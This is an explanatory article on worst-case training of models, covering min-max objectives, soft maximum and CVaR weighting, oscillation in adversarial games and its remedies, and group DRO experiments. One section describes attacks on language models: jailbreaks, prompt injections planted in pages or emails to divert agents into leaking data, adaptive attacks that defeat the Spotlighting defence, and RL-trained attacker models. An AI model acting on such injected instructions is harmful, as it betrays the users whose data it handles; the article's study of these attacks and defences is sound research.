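# Training AI Models on Their Worst Case: How Adversarial and Group-Robust Objectives Behave

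## What does it mean to train a model on its worst case?

A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training examples, a method called empirical risk minimisation. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

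Worst-case training tries to minimise a model's largest loss over some set of groups, inputs or attacks, rather than its average loss. The statistician Abraham Wald studied rules of this kind in the 1930s and 1940s, and the field of robust optimisation traces its history to him. Deep learning researchers adopted the robust optimisation view largely through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), whose goal was image classifiers that nobody could fool with tiny changes to a picture. Developers now apply the same idea to language models.

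The worst case matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because the harm from one rare failure can outweigh the benefit of good average behaviour. An assistant that gives dangerous help once in a million requests behaves excellently on average, but at a billion requests a day it fails a thousand times daily. The failure rate on ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to the rate under attack, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works will use it again and probably share it. Even without an attacker, an AI system that searches through thousands of plans for the one that a second model rates highest tends to find plans that the second model rates wrongly. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give much the same reason for abandoning the average in finance,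 healthcare and safety-critical learning, where rare and extreme losses dominate.

### The min-max objective

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $S$ for a set of cases and $L(\theta, s)$ for the loss on case $s$. The worst-case objective is then

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{s \in S}\ L(\theta, s)$$

Training a model on its worst case means choosing the parameters that make the largest loss in the set $S$ as small as possible. Most of the practical difficulty depends on what $S$ contains.

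The simplest choice is a short list of groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked partly with a language task in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the data often used words such as "never" and "nobody" in their contradictions, so a model can score well by treating any negation as a sign of contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues split the 206,175 training examples into six groups, by correct answer and by whether a negation word was present. The smallest group, sentences that do follow and contain a negation, had 1,521 examples. That is 0.7% of the data, and a model can fail on all of it with little effect on the average. A maximum over the six groups gives it the same standing as the others. (Group DRO, short for group distributionally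 robust optimisation, is the name for training on this objective.)

A second kind of set contains small changes to an input. For Mądry and colleagues the set held every perturbation $\delta$ that shifts each pixel of an image by no more than a fixed amount, for instance 8 steps on a scale of 255. Their formula has the maximum inside an average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

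Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label. Training minimizes the average loss over images, with each image under its own worst perturbation. An image that is hard for the model even under its mildest perturbation gets the same weight as any other, so this objective is less strict than minimizing the maximum loss over groups.

For language models, $S$ may be every prompt an attacker could write, with no equivalent of a pixel budget to limit it. The set includes paragraphs of spy fiction and strings of nonsense characters, and two prompts that differ by one word may produce quite different answers.

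Whatever the set, the objective combines two problems. The inner problem is to find the worst case for the current model, which amounts to attacking it. The outer problem is to change the parameters so that the loss on that case falls. Each outer step changes the model and may change its worst case, so the inner search has to run again. When the cases are inputs that make the model fail, the procedure is called adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly and 3.5% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, the same architecture classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% of attacked ones.

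### Danskin's theorem

The outer step needs the gradient of a maximum. Danskin's theorem, which comes from a 1967 book on the allocation of weapons, gives conditions under which this is the gradient of the loss at the maximiser. One can then find the worst case, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step on it, even though the worst case changes as the parameters move. The intuition is that close to the current parameters, the maximum and the loss on that one case are the same function, so they have the same slope.

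The training signal at each step therefore comes only from the worst case in the set, no matter how many other cases there are or how close their losses are to the maximum.

The theorem gives this gradient only if the loss varies smoothly with the parameters, the search has found the true maximum, and no other case ties with it. Mądry and colleagues conceded that the first two conditions fail for their networks, because the networks contain units with sharp corners and the search for attacks was approximate. They argued that training still worked, since the loss on attacked examples fell steadily. For ties, they offered a corollary that moving against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss.

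That corollary is false. Latorre and colleagues, in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (2023), gave a counterexample in which a step on an optimal adversarial example raises the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. To see how this can happen, suppose two attacks have losses $1 + a + 2b$ and $1 + a - 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the model's parameters. At $a = b = 0$, both losses equal 1. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient of the first loss sets $a$ to −0.1 and $b$ to −0.2. The first loss drops to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss has increased. Lowering $a$ alone would have reduced both. When several attacks tie for worst, the right direction depends on all of them, so a search that returns only one is not enough. Latorre and colleagues built a method that uses several maximisers and found it more stable on some networks. The ordinary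 method still did better on the most common network design, and they say that current theory cannot explain why.

### Four ways to weigh three groups

A training objective can fall between the average loss and the maximum loss. Suppose a model has losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 on three groups of equal size. The average weights each group's gradient by one third, while the hard maximum uses only the third group's gradient.

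Between them lies the soft maximum, also known as log-sum-exp:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of groups, $L_i$ is the loss on group $i$, and $t$ is a parameter that the developer sets. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) shows that the expression approaches the average as $t$ goes to zero and the maximum as $t$ grows without limit. Its gradient is a weighted average of the groups' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. At $t = 1$ the three weights are in the ratio 1.22 to 1.65 to 2.72, so the worst group receives a little under half of the total weight. At $t = 5$ it receives about nine tenths.

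Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it as the largest weighted average of the $N$ losses when no weight may exceed $1/(\alpha N)$. With three groups and $\alpha = 2/3$, the cap is one half, so the two worst groups each get half the weight in the gradient. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the cap rises to two thirds, so the worst group gets that much and the middle group gets the remaining third.

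| Objective | Weight on loss 0.2 | Weight on loss 0.5 | Weight on loss 1.0 | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Soft maximum, t = 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Soft maximum, t = 5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| CVaR, α = 2/3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| CVaR, α = 1/2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Hard maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Each of these objectives can be described as an opponent spreading one unit of weight over the groups to make the weighted loss as high as possible. If the opponent must spread the weight evenly, the result is the average loss. An unrestricted opponent puts all the weight on the worst group, since no mixture of groups can have a higher loss than its worst member. CVaR caps the weight on each group. The soft maximum sets no cap but subtracts a penalty for uneven weights from the weighted loss, and the penalty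 shrinks as $t$ rises.

If the second group's loss rises above the third's, the hard maximum moves all of its weight to the second group at once, while the soft maximum shifts it gradually. The soft maximum loses this advantage when $t$ is very large, because its curve sharpens in proportion to $t$.

Concentrating the signal also makes it noisier. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Levy and colleagues show that the number of gradient evaluations needed to optimise CVaR grows as $1/\alpha$, so training on the worst 1% takes roughly a hundred times as many as training on the average. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general. When the data have heavy tails, meaning that huge losses are rare but not negligible, Mulumudi and colleagues prove that a single observation can change which model CVaR training selects, even if one model is clearly best across the whole population.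 The chance of this is small, but more careful estimation cannot remove it.

### When the inner search falls short

Finding the worst of three groups only takes comparing three losses, but finding the worst perturbation or prompt requires a search, which can return the wrong case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) gives a small example with one parameter $\theta$ and an input $x$ between −1 and 1. The loss is $(\theta x)^2$ when $\theta x$ is positive and zero otherwise. At $\theta = 1$, the worst input is $x = 1$, where a gradient descent step correctly shrinks $\theta$. But the loss has zero slope at $x = 0$ and at every negative $x$. A search that starts there and follows the slope never moves, so the gradient used to update $\theta$ is also zero, and training stalls while the model remains vulnerable.

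It is more worrying when training fails but appears to succeed. The loss on any case the search finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum loss, and reducing that bound doesn't guarantee that the maximum falls. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against a fast attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The network correctly classified 95.1% of images altered by that attack, but 0.0% of images altered by an attack that takes many small steps within the same limit on pixel changes.

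For images, they had some reason to trust the stronger search. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the end points lay far apart but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. This suggests that gradient methods would rarely find a much worse perturbation, even if one exists. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes a similarly practical view that training with an inexact search works well, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training, even though the theorem does not strictly apply.

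*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) offers no comparable evidence for text, and its account of the problem is discouraging. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker cannot change a prompt by a tiny amount the way they can change a pixel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. One well-known gradient-guided method spends 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, on a single 20-token suffix, whereas the image attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training on CIFAR-10 took seven steps. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and they report that skilled people routinely beat the automated methods. For language models, then, the "worst case" in worst-case training is always the worst case that a search has found.

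### Attacks on language models

Two kinds of attack recur in this field. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model by writing a prompt that gets it to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user by hiding an instruction in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read, to try to divert the agent from its task and make it, for example, forward private data.

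Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked test cases in which the attack works. The rate depends heavily on whether they count attempts or cases. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and an attacker makes ten independent attempts per case, the rate is 10% per attempt and 65% per case.

A static attack is written in advance and does not change to suit the model under test, while an adaptive attack is fitted to the model or defence it targets. Nasr and colleagues tried both on Spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text an agent reads, such as a web page or file, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. Static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, but an adaptive search succeeded in more than 95%.

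Many adaptive attackers, and many of the models that defend against them, are trained by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. This suits text because it requires only a score at the end, not a gradient through the prompt. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking language model this way using GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation. The "group" is this batch of samples, unrelated to the groups in group DRO. If one of eight attacks earns a reward of 1 for succeeding and the rest earn 0, the successful one gets a score of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4 each, so training makes attacks like the successful one more likely. If all eight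 fail, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that prompt.

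## Why does worst-case training oscillate, and what steadies it?

Ordinary training usually settles because the gradient and therefore the steps shrink as the parameters approach a minimum. Worst-case training often keeps moving, for three reasons. First, two cases may be almost equally bad, so a step that improves one makes the other the worst. Second, the inner search may be a learner, such as an attacking model, and two learners that respond to each other can cycle without settling. Third, a model can lose its resistance to a case once that case drops out of training. These problems can occur together, but a remedy for one may not fix another.

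### Switching between near-tied cases

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and serves two groups, with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. The larger of the two losses is minimized at $\theta = 0$, where both equal 1. The average loss, $\theta^2 + 1$, is also minimized there. Gradient descent on the average with step size 0.1 multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8 at each step, so $\theta$ converges to 0.

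Training on the hard maximum, by contrast, makes $\theta$ oscillate. When $\theta$ is positive, the second group is worse off, and a step moves $\theta$ to $0.8\theta - 0.2$. When $\theta$ is negative, the first group is worse off, and a step moves it to $0.8\theta + 0.2$. Starting from 1, $\theta$ goes to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02, −0.18, 0.06 and −0.16, and eventually alternates between about +0.11 and −0.11, where the worst-case loss is 1.23. The steps don't shrink to zero because the worst-case loss has a sharp corner at its minimum, with a slope of 2 just to the right of zero and −2 just to the left.

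Smaller steps make the jumps smaller. At step size 0.01, $\theta$ ends up between +0.01 and −0.01 with a worst-case loss of 1.02, but takes about ten times as many steps to get there. Developers can instead start with large steps and shrink them. If the losses are convex and the step sizes go to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite, $\theta$ converges to the minimum.

The losses of neural networks are not convex, but a weaker guarantee still holds. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) proves that gradient descent with suitably small steps reaches a nearly stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves the worst-case loss by much. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that the inner search always returns a case whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the true maximum. The remaining error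 shrinks as training gets longer, down to a floor proportional to $\epsilon$. For a short list of groups, $\epsilon$ is zero because training can compare all their losses, but nobody knows how large it is for prompts. A nearly stationary point can also be a poor solution. Finding the best solution is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently, and *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) gives a more recent hardness result.

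Softening the weights removes the corner. For these two groups, the gradient of the soft maximum with sharpness $t$ is $2\theta + 2\tanh(2t\theta)$, which shrinks to zero as $\theta$ does. Here tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. At step size 0.1, $\theta$ settles at 0 for any $t$ below 4.5. At $t = 5$ the curve is too steep for the step size, and $\theta$ jumps between about +0.06 and −0.06. A softer objective is easier to train on but approximates the worst case less closely. With $N$ groups, it can lie below the true maximum by up to $(\log N)/t$, whether or not the losses are convex.

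### Two learners going in circles

The second example is a game with payoff $xy$. One player sets $x$ to make the payoff small, while the other sets $y$ to make it large. At $x = y = 0$ neither player can gain by moving alone, which makes this point a Nash equilibrium. If both players take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time, the new values are

$$x' = x - 0.1y, \qquad y' = y + 0.1x$$

The squared distance from equilibrium becomes $(x - 0.1y)^2 + (y + 0.1x)^2$. The cross terms cancel, leaving $1.01(x^2 + y^2)$. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as they started.

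Each step runs at right angles to the line between the players and the equilibrium, so even a tiny step leaves them slightly farther away. With steps of 0.01, the players need 10,000 steps to move as far around the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by a factor of 1.65 instead of 145. Decaying steps can stop the players from spiraling outward but can't bring them closer to the equilibrium, so the remedy that worked for switching fails here.

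If the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new value of $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$ stays exactly constant. The players then follow a nearly circular ellipse around the origin, completing a lap about every 63 steps without drifting away or converging.

Researchers have studied this rotation closely in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a GAN to two parameters: the single number the generator outputs and the slope of the discriminator, which is a straight line through zero. The real data are all at zero. Near equilibrium this game behaves like $xy$. When the generator's output is away from zero, the discriminator's slope steepens and pushes the output towards zero. The slope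 is steepest just as the output reaches zero, so the output overshoots, and the same happens on the other side. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous steps increase the distance from equilibrium at every learning rate. In their simulations, alternating steps circled with no sign of convergence.

The path circles the equilibrium, so one remedy is to average all the positions along it. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) states the standard guarantee, known as average-iterate convergence. The loss must be convex in the minimising player's parameters and concave (dome-shaped) in the maximising player's, and both players must stay within a bounded region. If they take $T$ steps of a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, their average position is an approximate equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. In the $xy$ game, 1,000 simultaneous steps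 of size 0.032 leave the players 1.67 times as far from the centre as they began, but their average position is within a tenth of the starting distance from it.

For neural networks the convexity condition fails, and averaging the weights of two networks can produce one that behaves like neither. Developers could instead keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each request. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, reject this for large language models because it would take too much storage and computation. Developers normally release the model from the end of training, so they need last-iterate convergence, in which the final parameters themselves approach the equilibrium.

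### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method corrects the direction of the steps. Both players take a trial step and compute their gradients there, then use those gradients to take the real step from their original positions. In the $xy$ game with step size 0.1, each update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.9901, so the players spiral inward.

An optimistic update gets a similar effect from one gradient per step. It moves along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing that the gradient will go on changing as it just did. For a player minimising over $x$ with step size $\eta$ and gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, the rule is

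$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2\eta\, g_t + \eta\, g_{t-1}$$

The following table compares the methods in the $xy$ game, for players who start at distance 1 and take 1,000 steps of size 0.1.

| Method | Gradients per player per step | Final distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1 | 145 |
| Alternating steps | 1 | about 1 |
| Alternating steps, average of the path | 1 | under 0.03 |
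| Extragradient | 2 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.006 |

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that in bilinear games, the final position of the optimistic method lies within a neighbourhood of the equilibria that shrinks with the step size. A bilinear game is one like $xy$, whose payoff is linear in each player's parameters when the other's stay fixed. These games are convex-concave, so the proof does not cover neural networks.

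### A faster inner learner

Another remedy, called timescale separation, is to let the inner learner move faster than the outer one by giving it larger or more frequent steps. If the inner learner always finished its search before the outer learner moved, the outer learner would be descending the worst-case loss, and the two would not circle each other.

One of the functions that Jin and colleagues plot, $f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, shows how the players' relative learning speeds affect oscillation. For any $x$, the maximising player's best reply is $y = 2.5x$. The loss is then $5.25x^2$, so the minimising player should choose $x = 0$. This choice is best only because the maximising player would respond to a change in $x$. If $y$ stayed fixed at 0, moving $x$ in either direction would lower the loss. When both players learn at the same speed in very small steps, they circle the point where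 $x$ and $y$ are both 0. They spiral inward if the maximising player learns faster and outward if it learns more slowly.

Jin and colleagues call a point a local minimax point if the outer player cannot gain from a small move once the inner player has made its best nearby reply. They argue that this suits adversarial training better than Nash equilibrium does, since the attacker moves second and sees the model. They prove that as the ratio of the players' speeds grows without limit, the stable resting points of gradient training are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. The result does not require convexity, but it covers only where training can come to rest, and training may never do so. No fixed ratio works for every function. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) combines different speeds with the extragradient method, partly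 because different speeds alone miss some local minimax points. In practice developers have to tune the ratio, and *Orthogonal Updates for the Win* (2026) notes that the best step sizes depend on properties of the problem such as curvature and gradient noise.

Speeding up the inner learner does not make the $xy$ game converge. If $x$ is positive, a larger $y$ is always better, so the inner learner has no best reply to reach. Mescheder and colleagues found that different speeds did not help their two-parameter GAN either. Adding a penalty on the size of $y$ does help. It changes the payoff to $xy - \frac{c}{2}y^2$, which makes $y = x/c$ the best reply. With small steps, any positive $c$ turns the circle into an inward spiral, and at $c = 2$ or more the rotation disappears. The corresponding penalty for GANs limits how steep the discriminator is around real images. With this penalty, Mescheder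 and colleagues prove, without assuming convexity, that a broad class of GANs converges if training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough.

### Forgetting cases that have left training

In the two-group example, the groups conflicted because no value of $\theta$ could bring both losses to zero. Forgetting can happen even without such a conflict. Suppose a model could resist both attack A and attack B, and training on A has lowered A's loss. B is now the worst case, so all the weight moves to B. Because the same parameters determine the model's response to both attacks, updates for B can undo what the model learned about A, and nothing in the objective prevents this.

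If the inner search finds A again, training will bring the loss on A back down, producing another kind of oscillation. If the search no longer finds A, as may happen when an attacking model has started producing different attacks, the loss on A can rise without appearing in the training metrics.

The direct remedy is replay, in which developers store old attacks and mix them into later training so that they still affect the gradient. Replay protects only against the stored attacks and takes up part of every batch. A related approach is to train against past versions of the opponent, as in fictitious play, where each player makes the best reply to the other's whole record of moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who trains only against the opponent's latest move cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back again. A player who trains against the full record still changes moves, but the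 three become equally frequent over time. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Her theorem requires exact best replies, which gradient training of a neural network does not supply, and it applies to the average of past play, not the latest move. Developers of language models also use several opponents at once. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against a varied collection of defenders and describes the training as healthy and stable.

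### Instability in real networks

Oscillation is harder to measure in a large network than in a two-parameter game because nobody knows where the equilibrium is. Mescheder and colleagues say they have no measure that reliably detects a failure to converge in high-dimensional problems. They therefore began with two-dimensional data, training six GAN architectures on four datasets for 50,000 iterations with each of five methods. Their gradient penalties did slightly better than training without a penalty. The difference was much larger on images, where the generator soon collapsed to a narrow range of outputs without a penalty. Adding one made training stable on all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and on faces at 1024 × 1024 resolution.

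Daskalakis and colleagues trained GANs to reproduce a known distribution of six-letter DNA sequences, using 40,000 samples and 50 independent runs for each optimiser and learning rate. When they selected models by their loss on held-out data, optimistic updates came closer to the true distribution than ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum. Extra discriminator steps can interfere with optimism. The optimistic method did better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five, probably because extra steps make the opponent's next gradient harder to predict. In their small simulated games, extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycles more than any other change to ordinary gradient descent, but never removed them.

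Oscillation still occurs in newer image generators. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) shows ordinary min-max training cycling in a simple game and reports that a correction from control theory removes oscillations both in that game and in a much larger system, the image generator StyleGAN2-ADA.

The same mathematics is now used to align language models. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns a scoring rule from people's comparisons of responses and trains the model to score highly. A single score cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback therefore treats alignment as a game and trains the model to win at least half of its comparisons against any opponent.

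Zhou and colleagues built an extragradient method for this game and proved last-iterate convergence when the model has a separate parameter for every possible response, which no real language model has. They then trained Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, for 10 epochs (passes through the data) with each of six methods, using a second Gemma model as the judge. Their method beat the starting model in 77.4% of comparisons, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD, the next best, and 72.8% for online mirror descent, which has only an average-iterate guarantee. Nash-MD also has a last-iterate guarantee, so that guarantee alone can't explain the ranking. Win rates also don't measure oscillation directly. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play, where a model trains against itself, and adds a stabilising step that it also applies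 to language models.

In theory, many methods for this game solve a full inner optimisation problem at every round. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, tested three of them on artificial games with 10 or 100 possible responses, using 10 inner steps per round. All three failed to converge, even after an extensive search for good settings. Chen and colleagues suspect that 10 inner steps were too few, but the methods already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as single-step methods. Their own optimistic method converged in the 10-response games after oscillating early on. Their proof of convergence requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, and they lacked the resources to test the method on a language model.

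The closest test of these remedies in safety training is *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026). The method trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average safety score above a threshold. A multiplier sets how much safety counts, rising when the score is below the threshold and falling when the score is above it. The model and the multiplier can therefore chase each other much as $x$ and $y$ do. In a toy version with one prompt and two possible responses, the standard method kept oscillating around the right answer, while an optimistic version converged to it. For realistic models, Li, Ju and Shroff prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the best solution, and only if each computed update stays close to the exact one.

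They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 27,000 prompts, applying the optimistic correction only to the multiplier. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept competitive helpfulness scores, while the standard method ended with worse safety. However, they deliberately chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The experiment is good evidence that optimistic updates help when training is unstable, but it doesn't show how often safety training becomes unstable at ordinary step sizes.

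## Why did group-robust training first fail, and what fixed it?

Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks trained with group DRO often did no better on their worst group than networks with ordinary training. The networks had learned every training example in every group, so the worst-case objective had almost no loss left to reduce, but they failed on new examples from the rare groups.

### Birds on the wrong background

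A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in most of the training data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study one. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds in a forest.

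| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these 4,795 images but wrong on all 240 in the two small groups.

The second image dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, which the network classifies as blond or dark-haired. Only 1,387 show blond men, so a network can use signs of gender to predict hair color. The third dataset is MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task in which negation words are associated with contradiction.

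### The group DRO algorithm

Group DRO gives each group $g$ a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to one, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

The weights start out equal. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Pick a group uniformly at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
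3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by its group's weight.

Because of the uniform draw, the 56 waterbirds on land come up as often as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

The earlier example of three groups with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 shows how fast the weights move. If the step size is 1 and all three weights change at once, one update from equal weights gives 0.22, 0.30 and 0.49, the same weights as the soft maximum at $t = 1$. Ten such updates with unchanged losses multiply the starting weights by $e^{2}$, $e^{5}$ and $e^{10}$, which puts about 99% of the weight on the worst group.

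The weights also depend on past losses. If training now cuts the worst group's loss to 0.2 while the middle group stays at 0.5, the former worst group keeps the larger weight for another 16 updates. This lag makes switching between nearly tied groups less abrupt. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm's running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training. They prove that, for convex losses, the average iterate converges at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

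### When every training loss reaches zero

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, with standard settings until they fit the training set, which took up to 300 epochs on Waterbirds. Both ordinary training and group DRO reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group in the training data. On test data, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO on Waterbirds, 41.1% with both on CelebA, and 65.7% and 66.4% on MultiNLI. Average test accuracy with either method was about 97% on Waterbirds, 95% on CelebA and 82% on MultiNLI.

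If a model has almost no loss on any training example, its average loss and its worst-group loss are both near zero. The group-robust objective therefore has nearly the same value for a network that recognises waterbirds by their shape as for one that uses the background and has memorised 56 exceptions. The algorithm also stalls, because at zero loss the multiplier on each group's weight is $e^0 = 1$, so the group weights stop changing, and the gradients shrink along with the losses.

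The Waterbirds result doesn't quite fit this account. Sagawa and colleagues say group DRO brings no improvement in this regime, but on Waterbirds it gained 17 points with perfect training accuracy. The weights affect early training, before the losses vanish, and some of that effect may have survived.

### Keeping the network from memorising

The fix was regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One form is an $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. The usual $\lambda$ for ResNet-50 is 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other form is early stopping, for which they trained for only one epoch on the two image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, in percent, for ordinary training and then for group DRO.

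| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

When a model can't fit every training example, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, because errors on such a small group barely raise the average loss. Group DRO got 97.5% of them right, and most of that accuracy carried over to test images.

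The table overstates group DRO's advantage, though, because strong regularisation made ordinary training worse on both image datasets. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. The paper is known for these gains of roughly 10 to 40 points. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively.

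Even these gains depend on how thoroughly the baseline is tuned. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, against 87.1% for group DRO, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The gap was larger on CelebA, at 79.7% against 86.9%, and on MultiNLI, at 10 points. So a good part of the original improvement on images seems to have come from settings that suited the worst group, which ordinary training can also use.

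Small groups remain easier to memorise than large ones, even with strong regularisation. On Waterbirds, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. At $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and 0.03 for the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and by about one point on CelebA, while average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$, the adjustment was too large and the large groups did worse.

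### Why weights fade in long training

Group DRO is one of many methods that reweight examples, and the same weakness shows up in the simplest of them. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number, for instance to make up for a group's rarity. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights changed the networks' decisions early on. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test images that a network called dogs had no clear relation to its weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting, which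 probably raises the 82%.)

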